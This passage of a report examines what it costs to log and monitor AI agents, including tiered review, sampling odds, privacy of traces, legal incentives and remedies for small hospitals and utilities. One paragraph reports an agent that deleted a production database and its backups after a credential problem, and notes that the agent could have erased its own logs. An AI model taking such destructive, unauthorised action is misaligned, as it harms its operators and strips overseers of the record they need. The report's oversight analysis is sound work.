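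A common format doesn't give the hospital a right to the data, so the contract has to grant one. The law firm Snell & Wilmer gives brokers similar advice in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025). It interprets FINRA's report as a warning that brokers' logs haven't kept up with the complexity of their automated systems, and advises brokers to negotiate terms on permitted actions, auditability and real-time monitoring. It also notes that outside suppliers increasingly build autonomous features into their platforms, so a contract signed for a simple tool may now cover an agent.

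For control systems, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest contracts that require suppliers to describe every AI feature and tell customers of any signs that the AI can give bad advice. Customers should be able to switch off AI features and control how the supplier uses their data. A buyer of any of the three example agents could also require a deadline for handing over complete traces, permission to show them to investigators, and a copy of all records when the contract ends. A hospital can test these promises before it signs by running an invented patient through the system and asking for the trace.

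### Is complete logging unaffordable?

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call makes the data impractically expensive for a company to store and process. An estimate based on current prices supports their claim about processing costs but not about storage costs.

Suppose a large hospital's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, and each trace takes up 2 MB:

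10,000 × 2 MB × 365 days = 7.3 TB a year

The estimate uses these prices:

- **Plain storage** costs $0.0265 per GB a month in an example for data tables in AWS's *Amazon S3*, the price page of Amazon's storage service.
- **Searchable logs** cost $0.50 per GB to take in and $0.03 per GB a month to keep, according to AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Costs*.
- **AI review** with Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens in Anthropic's *Pricing*. At roughly four characters per token, a 2 MB trace is about 500,000 tokens and costs $1 to read.
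- **Human review** depends on pay. Becker's Hospital Review gives the median for US registered nurses as $97,550 a year, or about $46.90 an hour for a 40-hour week.

| | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | 7,300 GB × $0.0265 × 12 months | $2,300 |
| Searchable logs | 7,300 GB × ($0.50 + 12 × $0.03) | $6,300 |
| AI review of every trace | 3.65 million traces × $1 | $3.65 million |
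| Nurse review, three minutes per trace | 182,500 hours × $46.90 | $8.6 million |

Review accounts for most of the cost. Having an AI model read every trace costs almost 600 times as much as keeping the traces searchable, and the nurses' wages come to more than twice the AI bill. The three minutes of nurse time is a low estimate. A 2 MB trace contains about 375,000 words and would take around 25 hours to read in full, so the nurse could check only a summary. Searching the logs for a particular fault costs far less. At AWS's price of $0.005 per GB, one search through the whole year would cost about $37.

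The total depends heavily on the choice of AI reviewer, but even the cheaper options cost far more than storage. Anthropic charges half price for work that doesn't need an immediate answer, which brings the bill down to about $1.8 million. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for that more capable model, or $14.6 million a year, which is more than the nurses' wages in the table. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cost of about $0.60 per task for using Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in test tasks for AI systems, which would come to $2.2 million for the hospital. The Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. This is plausible for a full review, since the reviewing model has to read much of what the agent read.

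Expert time is also expensive before any review begins. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* found that scoring guides written by clinicians cost about 1,000 times as much as those written by a language model, and concluded that the availability of experts is the main limit on evaluation.

The estimate leaves out the cost of the engineers who connect the systems, which is probably large in the first year. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, also lists delay and the need for human attention as drawbacks of monitoring.

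### How large is a trace?

The 2 MB figure is an assumption, and real traces vary widely in size. At the low end, *Proof of Execution* (2026) measured about 1.1 KB for a compressed trace of eight events. That trace excludes the inputs the agent read, and including them could make it 10 to 100 times larger.

*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents leave on disk, including logs, saved states and debugging files. In one company's system for preparing supply-chain quotes, the median task left 715 KB, but one task in ten left 81 MB or more. The system accumulated about 56 GB over roughly 1,000 rounds of work. At that average, the hospital's 10,000 daily tasks would produce about 204 TB a year, 28 times the original estimate. Searchable logs would cost about $176,000, which is a serious expense for a small organisation but far less than the cost of reviewing everything.

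Much of this data is repeated because some agent frameworks (the software on which developers build agents) save the entire history again after every step. Yu and colleagues had agents read the same 2 KB status file 200 times, and one framework saved 323 MB of data. If a framework saves the full history at each step, it stores the file 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 times. The grid agent could easily have this problem because it reads measurements all day.

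The remedy is to store each piece of content once and refer to it afterwards. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this cut storage by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and the conversations could still be reconstructed exactly. An AI reviewer could make a similar saving by reading each passage only once. If the hospital's traces were as repetitive as the least repetitive in the tests, its $3.65 million bill would fall to about $760,000.

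Developers should also check what their framework keeps before relying on it. Among frameworks that solved every task in the main test, the amount kept differed by a factor of almost 16, and one framework kept nothing. A hospital using that framework with its default settings would have no trace to investigate.

An independent second record is affordable too. *Hearsay* (2026) recorded coding agents' activity from outside the agents' own software. The second record needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the first, and the prototype's storage format took 2.78 times as much. Plain storage for the second record would cost the hospital between $2,500 and $6,500 a year. The recording added about a millisecond to each call, which matters to a fast trading program but not to a triage agent.

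### Monitoring in tiers

Since companies can't afford to review everything closely, Srikumar and Nguyen want them to concentrate on the agents that can do the most harm. They recommend two choices: which details to log, and which agents to monitor heavily. A hospital could divide its 10,000 daily tasks like this:

| Tier | Tasks per day | Traces stored | AI review | Nurse review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
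| High: triage | 100 | All | All | 20 |
| Medium: messages to patients | 900 | All | 90 | 9 |
| Low: internal summaries | 9,000 | All | 90 | 9 |

At the earlier prices, 280 AI reviews a day cost about $102,000 a year, and 38 nurse reviews a day cost about $33,000. With searchable storage, the total is roughly $141,000 a year, about 1% of the cost of having both an AI model and a nurse review every trace.

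The saving depends on assigning tasks to the right tier. The hospital should choose the tier by what the triage agent can do, not by the agent's own answer, because a patient wrongly placed at level 4 looks like a low-risk case. For the same reason, it should draw most of the nurses' 20 triage reviews from levels 3 to 5.

Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer networks as a model for sampling, where security teams may log only one in every 1,000 packets of data. This works well for measuring traffic, because one packet from a large flow is much like the next. It works badly for rare failures. If the hospital samples one task in 1,000, the chance of missing all of k failures is:

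0.999ᵏ

If a hospital keeps a random 1 in 1,000 traces and 50 of its traces contain failures, it has a 95% chance of missing all of them. There would have to be about 3,000 failures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Sampling separate log entries would be even worse, because explaining an error requires a trace with every step that led to it.

It is therefore safer for the company to store every task and have people and AI models review a sample. If the hospital had stored only one task in 1,000, it would almost certainly not have trace T-4471. Although Srikumar and Nguyen also advise against logging every tool call, one failed tool call explained that case, and storage is cheap enough to log them all for high-risk agents.

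Sampled review still misses faults in the low tier. A fault that affects 1% of the hospital's summaries would turn up in about one reviewed trace a day, but one that affects one summary in 9,000 would turn up only about once every 100 days. Simple automatic checks, such as an alert for failed lookups, cost very little to run on every task and should cover all three tiers.

### Detailed logs and confidential data

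Privacy is a better reason than price to limit what a log contains, because a full trace holds much of the information an organisation tries hardest to protect.

| Example agent | What its trace can reveal | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Positions, limits and the reasons for changing them | Competitors, who could trade against the firm |
| Triage | Symptoms, medicines and the patient's own words | Anyone who wants to expose or blackmail a patient |
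| Grid | Which line would overload if another failed | Saboteurs |

The grid agent's rejected proposals are especially sensitive. The command gate described earlier blocks a proposal to open line B because losing line D would then overload line C. A record of a year's rejections like this would reveal the network's weak points. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that network diagrams and operating sequences remain useful to attackers for years, and that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers plan more targeted damage.

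The first protection is minimisation, which means recording no more than the purpose requires. The triage agent's trace needs the patient's medicines but not their home address. Software can also find and mask sensitive details. AWS charges $0.12 per GB for this in *Amazon CloudWatch*, or about $880 a year for the hospital's 7.3 TB. Masking names doesn't make a trace anonymous, because a receptionist might well recognise a 58-year-old man who checked in with chest pain at 14:02. Masking too much also destroys evidence. If the software removed the words "probably indigestion", it would hide a possible cause of the error.

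Access control can protect details that the hospital has to keep. Engineers investigating an outage usually need only error codes and times, while nurses reviewing triage decisions need the patient's words but not network addresses. The system should record who opens each trace. A trading firm might also require two people to approve access to its agent's strategy. Srikumar and Nguyen advise building rules about content, access and retention into the log format from the start, because adding them later is harder.

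Retention limits reduce how much an intruder can steal, but someone has to set them. Amazon's log service, for example, keeps data forever unless the customer sets a limit, according to AWS re:Post. A hospital could delete the patient's words after 90 days if nobody has questioned the case, and keep the times, versions and actions for longer, subject to the legal periods described earlier. Some triage errors come to light only after months, so the hospital could also keep samples of ordinary cases, under stricter access rules, for later investigators to use as a comparison.

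A central log makes investigations easier, but an attacker who breaks into it can find everything in one place. OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive content separately, which reduces this risk. If the central log holds only trace numbers, hashes and error codes, investigations take longer, but an attacker would not get patients' conversations or the grid's weak points from it.

The logs also have to be protected from the agent. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at the software company PocketOS that ran into a credential problem and deleted a production database and its backups. If the logs had been stored in the same place under the same permissions, the agent could also have deleted the record of what it did.

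### Why good records may not pay

The strongest financial reason to avoid detailed logs is that opponents in a legal case can use them as evidence. In a US civil case, each side can usually demand relevant records from the other. The SEC's case against Knight Capital included 97 warning emails that Knight's staff had not read. A patient suing a hospital could similarly use a log containing hundreds of unexamined alerts.

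Good records can also protect their owner. Trace T-4471 would help the hospital show that the records system had failed, and perhaps recover money from the system's supplier. Without a trace, a patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital's AI ignored a man with chest pain. But a company must decide about logging before it knows whether the records will help or hurt it, and a cautious lawyer may prefer fewer records. Companies generally must not destroy evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but that rule doesn't require them to create any.

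Reporting a failure has a similar problem, because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same triage agent, and one of them finds and fixes a dangerous fault. Reporting it would cost that hospital $5,000 in staff time and save each of the other 19 hospitals $1,000 in expected harm, or $19,000 in total. The hospital that writes the report gains nothing from it, because it has already fixed the fault, and the report may attract a lawsuit or bad publicity.

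Legal protection for reports can reduce this cost. A 2005 US law generally keeps out of court the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for specialised patient safety organisations, though it doesn't cover original patient records. Extending such protection to reports about agents would make sense if injured patients could still obtain the raw traces, which are their best evidence.

Suppliers don't appear to face much pressure either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for monitoring after deployment. Some suppliers may monitor their tools without a published plan, but few hospitals can have required one before buying.

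### Small hospitals and utilities

A small organisation runs fewer tasks and so pays less for storage, but its staff costs don't fall in the same proportion. Keeping one nurse on duty at all hours to respond to alerts takes 8,760 hours a year, or about $411,000 in wages at the US median. That would cost about $11 per patient in a department with 100 arrivals a day and $56 in one with 20.

Evidence in earlier sections suggests that this gap is real. About four in ten US hospitals in the national survey did not monitor their AI, and some power companies in the Spanish investigation needed outsiders to analyse their own data. The framework that Keyes and colleagues describe comes from Stanford, which is not typical. None of these sources measures how much harm the lack of staff causes.

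**Shared services** address the staffing problem most directly. If ten of the small departments shared one nurse, each would pay less than $6 per patient, as long as alerts were rare enough for one person to handle. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* advises central monitoring teams to ask local staff what data they need to see, and to settle who is responsible for finding the cause when performance falls. Each hospital would still need someone to go to the patient. A shared service is also a larger target for thieves, and it suits trading firms poorly because they would have to reveal their strategies to an outsider.

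**Procurement terms** cost the public little and can start with the next contract. A national health service or a large utility can refuse to buy an agent unless it gets access to the agent's traces. A rural hospital that makes the same demand may lose the supplier, but small organisations could adopt a large buyer's contract or negotiate as a group. Once a supplier has built a way to export traces for one customer, offering it to others should cost little.

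**Insurance** could reward monitoring with lower premiums. According to a summary by the newsletter rwatimes, the Partnership on AI's report mentions insurance schemes and procurement preferences as ways to strengthen market incentives. Insurers would need data on how often agents fail, but poor logging prevents them from getting it. They would also have to cover many claims at once if a fault in one model affected all its users. A $20,000 premium reduction would not persuade the hospital to spend $141,000 on monitoring, though it would more than pay for searchable logs.

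Of these remedies, only **mandates** also reach organisations that don't want to keep records. All high-frequency traders in the EU must store their orders for five years, so none gains an advantage by spending less on logs. But a mandate doesn't supply staff. A small hospital that must monitor its agent without extra money may assign the alerts to a nurse who is already busy, and so comply only on paper.

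Governments could pay for some of the shared staff, although security companies doubt that they will do enough. Chris Harris of the security firm DTEX told IT Brew that the US government lacks the resources to help private companies at the necessary scale but can share good practice. David Soto of Trellix, another security firm, called the government's current efforts "barely starting". Both firms have a commercial interest because they sell security products, but written advice alone wouldn't provide staff such as night nurses.

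It makes sense to combine these remedies according to what each part of the infrastructure costs. Regulators can require every high-risk agent to keep a basic trace, because even a small hospital can afford the storage. Continuous review costs far more, so a requirement for it should come with a shared service or public money. If neither is available, a small hospital or utility can still use an agent that only gives advice, as long as its staff have time to check each proposal.
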